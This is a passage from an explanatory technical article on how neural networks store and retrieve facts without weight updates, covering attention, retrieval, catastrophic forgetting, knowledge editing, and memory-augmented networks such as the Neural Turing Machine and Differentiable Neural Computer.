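# Learning Without Changing the Weights: Episodic Memory, Retrieval and In-Context Learning in Neural Networks

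## What is learning without changing the weights?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. A chatbot can still answer questions about a document it wasn't trained on if the user pastes the document into the conversation or a search tool fetches it. The system's later answers then depend on this new information, even though the weights haven't changed. The closest human ability is episodic memory, which is the memory of a particular experience after living through it once.

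### Weights, activations and tokens

A network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a non-linear function. The result is the unit's activation, which is an input to the next layer. The network keeps its weights from one input to the next but normally discards its activations once it has produced its output.

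Training compares the output with a target and measures the error, E. It then works out, for every weight w, how fast the error would change if that weight moved, and shifts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error:

new w = w − ε · ∂E/∂w

Here ∂E/∂w is the gradient of the error with respect to w, and ε, the learning rate, is a small constant that keeps each shift small. One round of these shifts is a gradient step. Fine-tuning means taking more of these steps on new data with a model that has already been trained.

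A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vectors through its layers and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The text the model can draw on at that moment, including instructions, documents and its own answer so far, is its context. A vector that represents a piece of text is an embedding. Training places the embeddings of similar texts close together, which makes it possible to search by meaning.

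### Attention as a lookup

Most language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. Its central operation, attention, lets the model draw on earlier tokens when it processes the current one:

output = softmax(q·K/√d) V

The query q is a vector of d numbers computed from the current token. K contains a key, also d numbers long, for each token in the context, and V contains a value vector for each token. The product q·K gives each token a score, which is high when its key and the query point in similar directions. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives positive shares that add up to 1. Multiplying these shares by V mixes the value vectors in those proportions.

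Suppose d is 4 and three tokens have scores of 6, 2 and 0. Dividing by √4 leaves 3, 1 and 0, which the softmax turns into shares of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The output is mostly the first token's value with a little of the other two mixed in, whereas an ordinary dictionary would return a single entry.

Dividing by √d helps with training. If the components of q and of a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so vectors with more components tend to produce larger scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a range where its gradients almost vanish, and scaled the scores down to prevent this.

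The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as a transformer of this kind generates its answer, so the system saves them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. In their survey *Learning to Remember*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe the cache as working memory by default. It becomes long-term memory only if the system explicitly stores it and reloads it in later sessions.

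### Three places for one fact

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) use an invented fact as an example: "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C." The example is useful because no model can have seen it before and because it contradicts what models have learned about metals. They pair it with five kinds of question. Two ask for the fact itself, one directly and one in different words. An application question asks how to make solid Zorvathine liquid, and a composition question asks whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. The fifth asks how the metal's response to cooling differs from that of an ordinary metal.

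A system can hold the fact in its weights, in its context or in a datastore, a searchable collection of items outside the network.

| | Weights | Context | Datastore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Gradient steps on examples of the fact | Adding the sentence to the input | Saving the sentence as a record, with its embedding |
| Reading | Running the network, with no separate lookup | Attention over the keys and values of the sentence | A search that copies matching records into the context |
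| Changing | More training, or direct editing of the weights | Replacing the sentence, or adding a correction after it | Editing the record |
| Losing | Later updates that disturb the same weights | The session ends, or the system drops old text to make room | Someone deletes the record, or the search misses it |

To write a fact into the weights of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, O'Neill and colleagues trained it on 24 varied examples. Some reworded the fact, some asked and answered a question about it, and others drew a consequence from it or contrasted it with common knowledge. In most runs they trained a LoRA adapter, a compact set of extra weights, and merged it into the model. In the others they updated all the weights. They then gave the model only the test question, so any knowledge of the fact had to come from its weights. A fact learned this way isn't stored in a single number that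 can be looked up. Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues (2026) caution in *From Observation to Intervention* that even when changing one component changes the answer, that component may be only one step in a process spread across the network. Because facts are spread across shared weights, an update for one fact also changes weights that serve others, which is how catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learning, happens.

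Putting the fact in the context takes far less work. O'Neill and colleagues placed the sentence in the original model's prompt, along with the question. Across their invented facts, the model answered 4% of the questions correctly without the fact in the prompt and 91% with it. The grading was lenient, since a reply to the vessel question passed if it merely stated that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C. The figures therefore measure access to the fact better than they measure reasoning with it.

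A datastore would keep the sentence as a record, perhaps with a source and a date. When a user asks how to make solid Zorvathine liquid, the system computes an embedding of the question, finds the records whose embeddings are closest to it, and copies them into the context. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The model then processes the fact as if the user had typed it. If the melting point turns out to be −20 °C, someone can edit that one record, and the next search will return the new figure.

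These kinds of storage are usually called parametric and non-parametric, terms that come from statistics. Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, in *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (2016), call a method parametric if it learns a function, typically with a fixed number of parameters, and does not keep the individual data points. In a non-parametric method, each data point has its own coordinates, and capacity can grow with the data. Weights are parametric memory and a datastore is non-parametric. Han and colleagues count the key-value cache as parametric because it sits inside the model's computation. But the cache gains an entry with every token and no training step writes to it, so it is non-parametric by the older definition.

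### What counts as a non-gradient method

A method is non-gradient if it stores a new item without taking a gradient step or changing the network's weights. In-context learning, in which the network uses facts or examples in the context to produce an answer, is non-gradient, and so is retrieval from a datastore. Recurrent models are also non-gradient when they keep a summary of the text in a fixed-size state and update it by a set formula as they process the text.

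Some methods look similar to users but don't qualify because they change weights. The survey *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates updates to a recurrent state from "optimization-based writing", in which a system adjusts memory parameters to minimise an explicit objective. Test-time training does this with gradient steps while the model is in use, so weights change even though a user may not notice a training run. Model editing doesn't qualify either, since it makes a lasting change to selected weights, however that change is calculated.

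A non-parametric memory still depends on trained weights. Queries, keys and values come from multiplying token vectors by matrices learned in training. The embeddings used in modern semantic search usually come from a trained network too. A network with random weights could hold the Zorvathine sentence in its context but couldn't use it. Kumaran and colleagues noticed this dependence in the memory network, an early question-answering system that found relevant sentences in a stored story by comparing feature vectors. Its answers relied on both the individual sentences and representations built up slowly from a large body of text.

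### Complementary learning systems

The idea of pairing a slow learner with a fast store predates language models. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) developed it for the mammalian brain in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*. The neocortex is the brain's folded outer layer, and the hippocampus lies deep in the temporal lobe. The paper's evidence begins with amnesia. A patient known as HM had large parts of the hippocampal system surgically removed from both sides of his brain. Afterward, he had profound difficulty remembering new events and events from the weeks and months before the surgery, but his more distant memories and his intellect seemed intact. Patients with such damage can still learn skills through practice, such as tracing a figure seen in a mirror.

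Animal experiments point to a real change in the memory over time. In two studies, rats that received hippocampal lesions within 24 hours of an experience performed at chance when tested on it, while rats with later lesions did much better. Something outside the hippocampus must have grown stronger before the later lesions. If each memory had only sat in two stores, one fading fast and the other slowly, a longer wait before the lesion could not have improved performance.

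McClelland and colleagues propose that the hippocampus acts as a "teacher" to the neocortex. In their account, the hippocampus stores an experience quickly by substantially changing its own connections. During recall, rest or sleep, it reactivates the experience's pattern of activity in the neocortex, and each reactivation changes the cortical connections a little. After enough replay, the memory no longer needs the hippocampus.

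McClelland and colleagues used artificial networks to explain why a brain would not write new memories directly to the neocortex. They trained one network on statements about living things, for example that a robin can grow, move and fly. After 500 passes through the whole set, the network had formed similar internal patterns for similar things. This depended on changing the weights in small steps and mixing the examples together, so that the peculiarities of single items tended to cancel out while their shared structure built up. This process is too slow for a single urgent event. Kumaran and colleagues give the example of an animal that meets a lion at a watering hole. It needs to avoid the place after one encounter, but forcing the event into a slow network with large weight changes could damage what the animal knows about less threatening species.

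The hippocampus reduces this risk through pattern separation, using a sparse and distinct set of active neurons for each experience, even when two experiences are alike. A fragment of the experience, such as the sight of the watering hole, can later restore the rest through pattern completion. Pattern separation also weakens generalisation, because separate codes do not represent what experiences have in common.

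The 1995 paper described its account as provisional and noted that there was little direct evidence that the hippocampus reinstates patterns in the neocortex. By 2016 the evidence was stronger. Recordings from resting rodents had shown replay running about 20 times faster than the original activity, and disrupting the brain activity associated with replay had impaired memory consolidation in rats.

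Other findings led researchers to weaken, but not abandon, the division between a fast store of particulars and a slow learner of structure. In one experiment, rats spent weeks learning which flavour signalled food at which of six places in an arena. They then learned two new pairs from a single exposure each, and still remembered them after their hippocampus was removed two days later. Rats in an unfamiliar arena did not learn this quickly. Kumaran and colleagues concluded that the neocortex can learn quickly when new information fits what it already knows. They also proposed that the hippocampus contributes to generalisation. By recalling "A with B" and "B with C" together, it can support the inference that A and C belong together.

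### How far the analogy with machines goes

Artificial systems have benefited from the theory. The Deep Q-Network, which learned to play Atari games, kept a buffer of recent experiences and trained on random samples from it. Without this replay, its performance fell to at most about 30% of the normal level. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) likens in-context learning in language models to the hippocampus, and fine-tuning to consolidation during sleep. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) make the narrower proposal that retrieval can put a past experience back into the context, where the model can use details that its original training task did not need.

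*Position* (2026), which argues that general AI needs an explicit memory modelled on the hippocampus, rejects the comparison of language models with the neocortex as a store of facts. It places them closer to implicit memory, the kind behind skills and habits, because they learn statistically and only from an error signal, while people can take in a fact without first making a prediction error. This objection has some merit. McClelland and colleagues noted that implicit memories influence behaviour most when the later task closely matches the original one, and knowledge in weights can be similarly tied to the form in which it was learned. But the objection is more about what to call the slow system than about the reasons for having a fast one beside it. The 2016 version of the theory already treats factual, episodic and implicit memory as a continuum that draws on both systems.

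The parallel does not extend to mechanism. The hippocampus stores an episode by changing its synapses, the biological counterpart of weights, whereas a context or datastore leaves the network's weights unchanged. Salehjahromi and colleagues recommend comparing functions, such as how a partial cue recovers an item, and warn against calling a component an artificial hippocampus merely because it takes part in retrieval. Language models have no lived episodes to recall, and a retrieved "memory" is a record that software selected for storage. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect a trade-off between fast storage and general learning, but each machine has to be tested to find out how well it handles that trade-off.

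Replay is also missing. In ordinary use, no process transfers facts from the context into the weights, and systems that do this need a separate consolidation procedure. If a conversation about the metal Zorvathine ends and nobody has saved it, the model has no information about the metal in the next conversation.

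## Why is it hard to write one fact into the weights?

Fine-tuning a network on one new fact can damage older facts that share the same weights. Even when the network retains the new fact, it may produce that fact only if the question resembles the training text.

### Interference between two facts

A memory with two weights is enough to show the damage. It represents each question as a key, a vector x of two numbers, and its answer is the dot product w·x. With w = (1, 0), it correctly answers 1 for key A = (1, 0). Now it must learn to answer −1 for key B = (0.6, 0.8). It currently answers 0.6, so its output for B must change by −1.6.

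If the error is E = ½(w·x − target)², a gradient step takes the form

new w = w + ε (target − w·x) x

B has length 1, so one step with ε = 1 corrects the answer completely:

new w = (1, 0) − 1.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.04, −1.28)

The memory now returns −1 for B. Its output for A has fallen from 1 to 0.04, although the training did not involve A. This change of −0.96 is the correction, −1.6, multiplied by the overlap between the keys, A·B = 0.6. If B had been (0, 1), the overlap would have been zero and the output for A would have stayed at 1.

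Storing each key and its answer in a separate slot would have kept both facts. But the shared weights can generalise, and gave an answer of 0.6 to B before any training on it because B resembles A. This is useful when similar questions have similar answers, and it depends on the same overlap that causes the damage here.

The memory can hold both facts, since the weights (1, −2) give the correct answer for both keys. Alternating between the facts gradually moves the weights toward these values. After one more correction for A and another for B, the answer to A rises from 0.04 to 0.65, and further rounds bring it closer to 1. Mixing old examples with new ones, as in the replay that McClelland and colleagues proposed for the brain, repairs the damage to A that training on B alone would leave.

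### Catastrophic forgetting

McCloskey and Cohen demonstrated the problem in 1989 with a small network that learned addition, an experiment described in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999). The network first learned the 17 sums in which one of the numbers is 1, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and 1 + 9. It then trained on the corresponding sums for 2. Its accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five training trials, to 1% after ten, and to zero by 15. People who learn one list of word pairs and then a conflicting list also forget the first, but gradually.

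French attributed most of this forgetting to overlap between the network's internal patterns. Several early remedies made the patterns sparser, so that each one used fewer units. This reduced forgetting but made the networks worse at generalising to new examples and at telling examples apart. Some networks that failed every test on their old material could still relearn it very quickly, which suggested that part of it remained in the weights. Later work showed that this was not always so.

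In domains with a regular structure, pre-training a network on a random sample of examples also eliminated catastrophic interference in later learning. Language models are extensively pre-trained, but many facts, such as a stranger's birthplace, do not follow from any regularity.

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on invented biographies and then fine-tuned it on new people. Within a few hundred steps, its performance on the original people collapsed, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the fine-tuning data reduced the final loss but did not prevent the early drop.

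The network's attention patterns stayed stable throughout, and a simple network with no attention reproduced the main results. Zucchet and colleagues therefore concluded that the damage was mainly in the feed-forward layers, which earlier research had linked to storing facts. These layers alternate with attention in a transformer and process each token's vector separately.

### Unfamiliar facts and hallucination

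Damage to old knowledge can appear as hallucination, in which a model confidently gives a false answer. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied this question using PaLM 2-S, a Google language model. They first asked the model each question with ten different prompts, and for each prompt they took its most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled answers. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these answers was right. They then fine-tuned the model on question sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

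The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped at the best score on a separate set of questions, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts had done almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all and its other answers had suffered. A simple equation accounted for 86% of the variation in test accuracy:

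accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the fractions of the training set made up of known and unknown facts, respectively, that the model has learned. On test questions that the original model had reliably answered, a version trained only on unknown facts scored 95.6% at the early stopping point and 55.8% after full training.

Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the training had taught the model to answer without a basis in what it knew. Consistent with this, the harm extended to kinds of questions that were absent from the training data. Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" also removed the drop in accuracy between early stopping and full training, at least on the questions the model still answered. The researchers tested only one model.

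Later experiments provide more support for interference as an explanation. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In the smaller Qwen model, accuracy on familiar facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned new facts. To find the cause, they invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some places had realistic names, such as Bergadena, made from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random codes.

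The model learned all the new facts, whether they used realistic names or random codes. With a million realistic names, its accuracy on familiar facts fell by 39 points, but with random codes it fell by at most 4 points at any scale. This suggests that neither a habit of baseless answering nor a shortage of capacity was the main cause, since either should have done similar harm with the codes. Names that were part real and part code caused an intermediate drop. The model also forgot more when its internal vectors for the new names more closely resembled those for real cities.

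The explanation that Kaplan and colleagues offer has the same form as the two-weight example. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" as an answer about Milan:

change in score = ε × (push towards "Greece") × (key for Bergadena · key for Milan)

The model forgets that Milan is in Italy once "Greece" becomes a more likely answer than "Italy". This account predicts which facts a model is most likely to forget, but not exactly how many. The habit that Gekhman and colleagues described may still contribute, since the experiment with invented places used only one kind of question and could not show whether the harm spreads to other kinds.

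Some of the damage is avoidable. In the mixed training with real facts, Kaplan and colleagues penalized the model when its output probabilities moved away from those of an earlier copy of itself. This method, self-distillation, cut the loss of familiar facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. Penalizing changes to the weights themselves reduced the loss much less. Updating only the attention layers also protected old facts, but the model then learned only 1% of the new ones.

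### Twenty facts in sequence

Those models learned thousands of facts together, with familiar ones mixed in. A system that learns from daily use would receive facts one at a time. O'Neill and colleagues tested this case by writing twenty invented facts, like the one about the metal Zorvathine, into Qwen3 models one after another, so that each write changed the weights left by the one before.

They compared training on the same statement repeated in two formats with training on the 24 varied examples. After the twentieth write, they asked the model about the first nineteen facts without supplying those facts in the prompt. A model that recited the fact without answering the question got no credit.

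| Training of Qwen3-4B | Correct answers about earlier facts |
|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 1% |
| Distillation on the teacher's answers | 13% |
| Distillation on the student's answers, forward KL | 27% |
| Distillation on the student's answers, reverse KL | 31% |
| Varied examples | 46% |

In distillation, a "teacher" copy of the model has the fact in its prompt and a "student" copy does not. Training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's, using either answers the teacher has already written or answers the student writes itself. KL divergence measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities. Forward KL gives most weight to tokens with high probability under the teacher, and reverse KL to tokens with high probability under the student. All three kinds of distillation used the varied prompts, but none matched direct training on the varied examples.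 On a second set of invented facts, the model got 2.9% of answers right after training on repeated statements and 36.8% after training on varied examples.

Varied examples helped even immediately after a single write, before any forgetting could occur. Models trained on repeated statements often recited the fact without answering the question, so their score under lenient grading, which accepts recitation, was 26 to 28 points above their strict score. With varied examples, the gap was 3 or 4 points. Training eight times longer on the repeated statement did not help models use the fact more flexibly. Training on 24 different ways of asking for and restating the fact, with no worked applications, shrank the gap to 5.4 points. Training on synthetic rewrites of whole documents applies a similar idea to longer texts.

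In a further experiment, O'Neill and colleagues found that how well a model retained a fact depended on how it learned the facts that followed. They trained the model on one fact and then on ten others, and chose the type of training data for the first fact and the later ones independently. When the later facts used repeated statements, the model answered 9.0% of questions about the first fact correctly if that fact had also used repeated statements, and 7.8% if it had used varied examples. When the later facts used varied examples, the figures were 47.8% and 44.2%. Using varied examples for the first fact therefore gave it no clear protection against being forgotten.

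The size of the updates may explain part of this. Training repeatedly on one sentence changes the weights more than training for the same number of steps on varied examples, and O'Neill and colleagues did not control for this difference.

They also tried to separate the updates geometrically with O-LoRA, which penalises each new adapter if it reads from the same directions in the model's internal vectors as earlier adapters. This reduced the measured overlap from 0.0076 to 0.0029, on a scale where 1 means identical. Accuracy on questions that required applying or combining earlier facts was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it, too small a difference to establish a benefit. The overlap was already tiny without the penalty. The penalty also compares updates with each other, while the damage in the two-weight example comes from overlap between a new update and an old key. A second update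 can therefore be orthogonal to the first and still disturb the answer to the first question.

Some of the lost facts still influenced the model, but newer facts displaced them in its answers. O'Neill and colleagues tracked the probability that the model assigned to a standard sentence stating each fact. They looked at 54 cases in which a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact. In the median case, 69% of the original rise in the sentence's log-probability remained. About two-thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a fact written later. This evidence is indirect, since one sentence's probability doesn't show that anyone could recover a usable answer.

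The model still answered questions much better when the facts were in its prompt. After twenty writes with varied examples, it correctly answered about 46% of application and composition questions from its weights, and 77% when the researchers put each fact back in the prompt. The original model had scored 83% on such questions about other invented facts supplied in its prompt, so the writes had also weakened its use of context. Its average score on a small set of mathematics, general-knowledge and formatting tasks fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. The models tested were small, and most of the facts contradicted their existing knowledge, which may make forgetting worse than it would be with ordinary news.

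### Facts that only some questions reach

A model can also fail to produce a fact that it has learned well and has not forgotten. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, separated learning a fact from learning to retrieve it by training in two stages. Most of their experiments used Pythia-410M, a small open model, and made-up pairs of countries and capitals.

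In the first stage, one copy of the model learned 1,000 pairs only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B." Another copy learned the same pairs in five forms, including a question, a dialogue and a short label followed by a colon. In the second stage, both copies received identical training on 1,000 new pairs, all written as statements, so any difference in how they later retrieved the new capitals had to come from the first stage.

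Both copies completed "The capital of X is" correctly more than 99% of the time. Neither had been trained on the list form, "- Capital of X:". On that prompt, the copy trained only on statements scored 0.0%, while the copy with earlier practice in other forms scored 97.7%. The first copy still scored zero after four times as much training on the new facts. Earlier practice raised the list score even without the correct capitals, to 63.9% with wrong capitals and 90.0% with currencies.

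Accuracy depended heavily on the last few words before the answer. Changing the list entry to "- Capital of X is" raised the first copy's score from 0.0% to 94.8%. Jang and colleagues traced this to the hidden state at the final token before the answer, the vector the network has computed there from the text so far. Inserting this vector from a successful prompt into the failing list prompt raised accuracy to 96.3%. The reverse swap cut accuracy on the trained statement form from 99.7% to 2.3%. A vector from a prompt about a different country's capital worked almost as well, so the swap was not simply supplying the answer.

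The same vector also mattered during learning. In another experiment, Jang and colleagues kept the training sentences the same but, during training, shifted the hidden state before each answer towards the state that other forms of request produce. They removed the shift before testing. Accuracy on "The capital of X:" rose from 2.4% to 94.3%, even though they had not used that form to calculate the shift. Random shifts of the same size raised accuracy only to 10.0%. Gradient descent had apparently tied each fact to the internal state present when the model learned it.

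This may explain why varied examples help, and why a fact may leave a trace in the weights even when the model can't answer questions about it. But Jang and colleagues did not study forgetting, and their result depends on what a model has already learned. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 60.3% on the list form with no special practice. Practice also transferred poorly to some forms, and Pythia-410M reached only 16.5% on "X's capital is". The form of training also limits retrieval in the reversal curse, where a model trained on "A is B" cannot supply A when given B.

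### Editing the weights directly

Knowledge editing tries to avoid the side effects of fine-tuning by changing only the weights that seem to hold a fact. In ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), researchers first alter internal activations to find which layers affect the answer. They then treat a weight matrix W in a feed-forward layer as a memory that turns a key k into a value v = Wk. To change who is president of the United States, for example, the key is the activation at the last token of "United States". Gradient descent finds a new value that makes the model give the desired name, and a formula then changes the matrix in one step:

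new W = W + (v_new − v_old)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

C is the average of kkᵀ over keys from ordinary text. If C is the identity matrix, this is the same correction as in the two-weight example. Otherwise, C⁻¹ shifts the change towards directions that are rare in ordinary keys. If the correction for B in the two-weight example had to leave the output for key A unchanged, it would change only the second weight. The weights would then be (1, −2), which keeps both facts. MEMIT, a later method, extends ROME to many facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers.

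A single edit usually works, but long sequences of edits have damaged models. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) found that most editing methods could make only dozens of edits before the model's general performance declined, though a few could make thousands. In *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026), the editing method ROME lost all its earlier edits within 25 steps on two older models, and unrelated facts were lost too. Another method, MEMIT, did not fail this way in the same test on GPT-J, one of those two models.

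MEMIT fails in longer tests. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) describes making 2,000 edits to a Llama 3 model, 100 at a time. The edits and the model's general ability were stable at first, but both deteriorated rapidly after about 1,000 edits. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) used a more realistic evaluation and found that, after 1,000 sequential edits, all methods but one averaged only 9.3% success. The exception, a form of fine-tuning, reached 40.5%.

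Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, attribute the collapse to growth in the weights. With C set to the identity, each edit changes the squared size of the matrix as follows:

‖new W‖² = ‖W‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖²

In the two-weight example, replacing an answer of 0.6 with −1 raises the squared size of w from 1 to 1.64. In a language model, larger weights make the editor calculate larger new values, and writing those values enlarges the weights again. The researchers measured roughly exponential growth. To counter this, they scale every new value back to a size typical of the unedited model.

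They tested it on three models with about 19,000 single edits from ZsRE, a set of factual questions. At the end, 0% to 2% of the edits worked with unmodified MEMIT, compared with 92% to 97% with the scaled version. But on another benchmark, CounterFact, Llama 3's score for leaving neighbouring facts unchanged fell from about 90% before editing to 60% after about 21,000 scaled edits.

Another weakness of MEMIT is that it protects the original model's keys but not those of earlier edits. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared sequential edits with a single calculation that included all of them. In a test of 10,000 edits to a Llama 3 model, sequential MEMIT failed after about 2,000. So did AlphaEdit, which does take past edits into account, but the joint calculation continued to work. The weights could evidently hold the new facts, as (1, −2) could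 in the small example.

A sequential rule can give the same result as the joint calculation after every edit. It keeps a running sum of kkᵀ for all past keys, so each new correction accounts for the earlier ones. The two methods are mathematically equivalent, though rounding errors can build up over a long sequence of edits.

Other editors store edits outside the shared matrix. According to *MEMOIR* (2025), GRACE can keep thousands of edits in a separate codebook without altering the model's weights. *EngramEdit* (2026) writes edits into a conditional memory attached to the model, and they remained effective through 5,000 sequential edits, including when questions were reworded.

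## How does a network read and write a memory of its own?

GRACE and similar editors attach a separate store to a trained model. Starting in 2014, researchers also built networks that learned to use such a store during training. In most of these designs, the network queries the store with its own vectors and uses what it reads directly in its next calculation, rather than receiving it as text in a prompt.

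### Memory Networks

*Memory Networks* (Weston, Chopra and Bordes, 2014) described a question-answering system that stores each sentence of a story in its own slot. The system keeps adding sentences while in use, without changing its weights. To answer "Where is the milk now?", it scores every stored sentence against the question and picks the best match, "Joe left the milk". It then scores the sentences again, against both the question and that first match, finds "Joe travelled to the office", and answers "office".

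Picking a single best sentence makes training difficult. A small change in the weights usually doesn't change which sentence is picked, so the gradient contains no information about which other sentence would have been better. Weston and colleagues avoided this problem by training on stories with labels marking the relevant sentences, but few real collections of text have such labels.

Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015), in *End-To-End Memory Networks*, replaced the choice with a blend:

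p_i = softmax(u · m_i)

o = Σ p_i c_i

Here u is the vector for the question, and m_i and c_i are two learned embeddings of sentence i, which serve as its key and value. Two years later, transformers used the same attention lookup with an added division by √d. Every sentence now contributes a little to the answer, so the gradient reaches all of them and training needs only questions and answers.

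The system can add o to u and search again with the result. On questions that needed two sentences from the story, the error rate was 62.0% with one lookup and 15.6% with two. Training without the labels led to more errors, though. Across bAbI, a set of 20 artificial question-answering tasks, the average error was 12.6% with 1,000 training examples per task, against 6.7% for the version trained with labels. With 10,000 examples, the averages were 4.2% and 3.2%. Results on some tasks also varied widely with the random starting weights, so Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained each model ten times and kept the run with the lowest training error.

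### The Neural Turing Machine

A memory network writes each sentence to the next free slot. The Neural Turing Machine, which Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014) introduced in *Neural Turing Machines*, learns where to write as well as where to read. It has a controller, which is an ordinary neural network, and a memory matrix M with one row per slot. At each step the controller produces a weighting w, a set of shares over the slots that add up to 1. It reads a blend of the rows:

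r = Σ w(i) M(i)

Writing erases part of each row and then adds new content:

new M(i) = M(i) × (1 − w(i)e) + w(i)a

The controller also produces e, which sets how much to erase, and a, the content to add. Suppose two slots hold 5 and 4, the weighting gives them shares of 0.9 and 0.1, and the controller writes with e = 1 and a = 2. The first slot becomes 5 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.3, and the second becomes 4 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.8. The first slot doesn't hold exactly 2, and the second has changed too. This is a mild form of the interference that occurs in shared weights, and it shrinks as the weighting concentrates on one slot.

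The controller can find a slot by content, producing a key and comparing it with every slot. It can also move by location, shifting its previous weighting along by one slot. A program that multiplies x by y needs the second method, because it must find x whatever value x has. However, shifts tend to blur the weighting. If a shift puts 80% of the weight on the intended slot and 10% on each side, a weighting that was all on one slot becomes 0.1, 0.8, 0.1. The machine counters this by raising the weights to a power and rescaling them to sum to 1. Squaring these gives about 0.015, 0.97 and 0.015 after rescaling.

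Graves and colleagues trained the machine to copy sequences of up to 20 random vectors and then tested it on longer ones. It reproduced a sequence of 120 with few errors, although it repeated one vector, which put every later vector one place late. An LSTM, the standard recurrent network of the time, broke down soon after 20. Memory traces showed that the machine did better because it wrote each vector to the next slot, then jumped back to the start and read the slots in order, as a short program would. Its roughly 17,000 weights held this procedure, and the slots held the data. Adding slots would have added no weights, but the memory had only 128 slots, so longer sequences overwrote their own beginnings.

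### The Differentiable Neural Computer

Two years later the same laboratory, Google DeepMind, improved memory management with the Differentiable Neural Computer. This network tracks how much each slot is in use, so the controller can write to an empty slot or free an old one, as Wayne and Graves (2016) explain in *Differentiable neural computers*. It also records the order of writing in a link matrix, where entry L[i, j] gives the degree to which slot i was the next one written after slot j (*Memory and attention in deep learning*, 2021). The controller can follow these links forwards or backwards to replay a sequence.

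DeepMind trained the system on randomly generated graphs, then gave it a description of the London Underground and asked for a route from Moorgate to Piccadilly Circus. The weights contained a general method for finding routes, and the map was only in the memory. In a similar test on family trees, the system received only parent, child and sibling relationships and could answer questions such as "Who is Freya's maternal great uncle?"

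### Trouble with training and scale

These memories took a lot of computation and storage. A soft read or write touches every slot at every step, and training works backwards through the steps, so a simple implementation keeps a copy of the whole memory for each one. Rae, Hunt and colleagues (2016), in *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes*, measured how much computer memory a Neural Turing Machine used on a sequence of 100 steps. It used about 30 megabytes with 64 slots and 29 gigabytes with 64,000.

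Sparse memory access reads only the few slots closest to the query, typically four or eight, and writes either to slots just read or to the one unused for longest. With a million slots, this cut the time for one training pass from 12 seconds to 7 milliseconds. The sparse version learned about as well as the dense one, and better on some tasks. A sparse Differentiable Neural Computer solved 19 of the 20 bAbI tasks.

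Training was also unreliable. Franke, Niehues and Waibel (2018), in *Robust and Scalable Differentiable Neural Computer for Question Answering*, trained identical models from different random starting weights and found that some learned the tasks and others did not. In the failed runs, the memory had almost no influence on the answers. They suspected that the controller, which also has a direct connection to the output, learned to answer by itself while the memory was still returning noise. Randomly blocking part of this connection during training pushed the network to use its memory. Together with other changes, this reduced the variation between runs by up to 90%.

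Franke and colleagues also found that the computer hardly used the links between its slots when answering questions, although the linking mechanism took up half the memory needed for training. They removed it and kept lookup by content. The earlier Neural Turing Machine was also awkward to reimplement because its specification left out details such as the memory's initial contents, as *Implementing Neural Turing Machines* (2018) points out.

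### Learning a class from one example

A memory of this kind is well suited to learning from a single example. In 2016 Santoro and colleagues trained a variant of the Neural Turing Machine on Omniglot, a set of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Each episode assigned random labels to a few characters, so the weights could not learn which label went with which character. The network saw a drawing, guessed its label and received the correct one a step later. To do well, it had to store the pairing and retrieve it when the character appeared again.

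With five characters per episode, the memory-augmented network was right 82.8% of the time on a character's second appearance and 94.9% on its fifth. An LSTM scored 49.5% and 63.6%. Through gradient descent over many episodes, both networks had learned a procedure for taking in new characters without a weight update.

Matching Networks, which Vinyals and colleagues introduced the same year, dropped the learned writing. The system simply keeps the labelled examples and lets them vote:

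ŷ = Σ a(x, x_i) y_i

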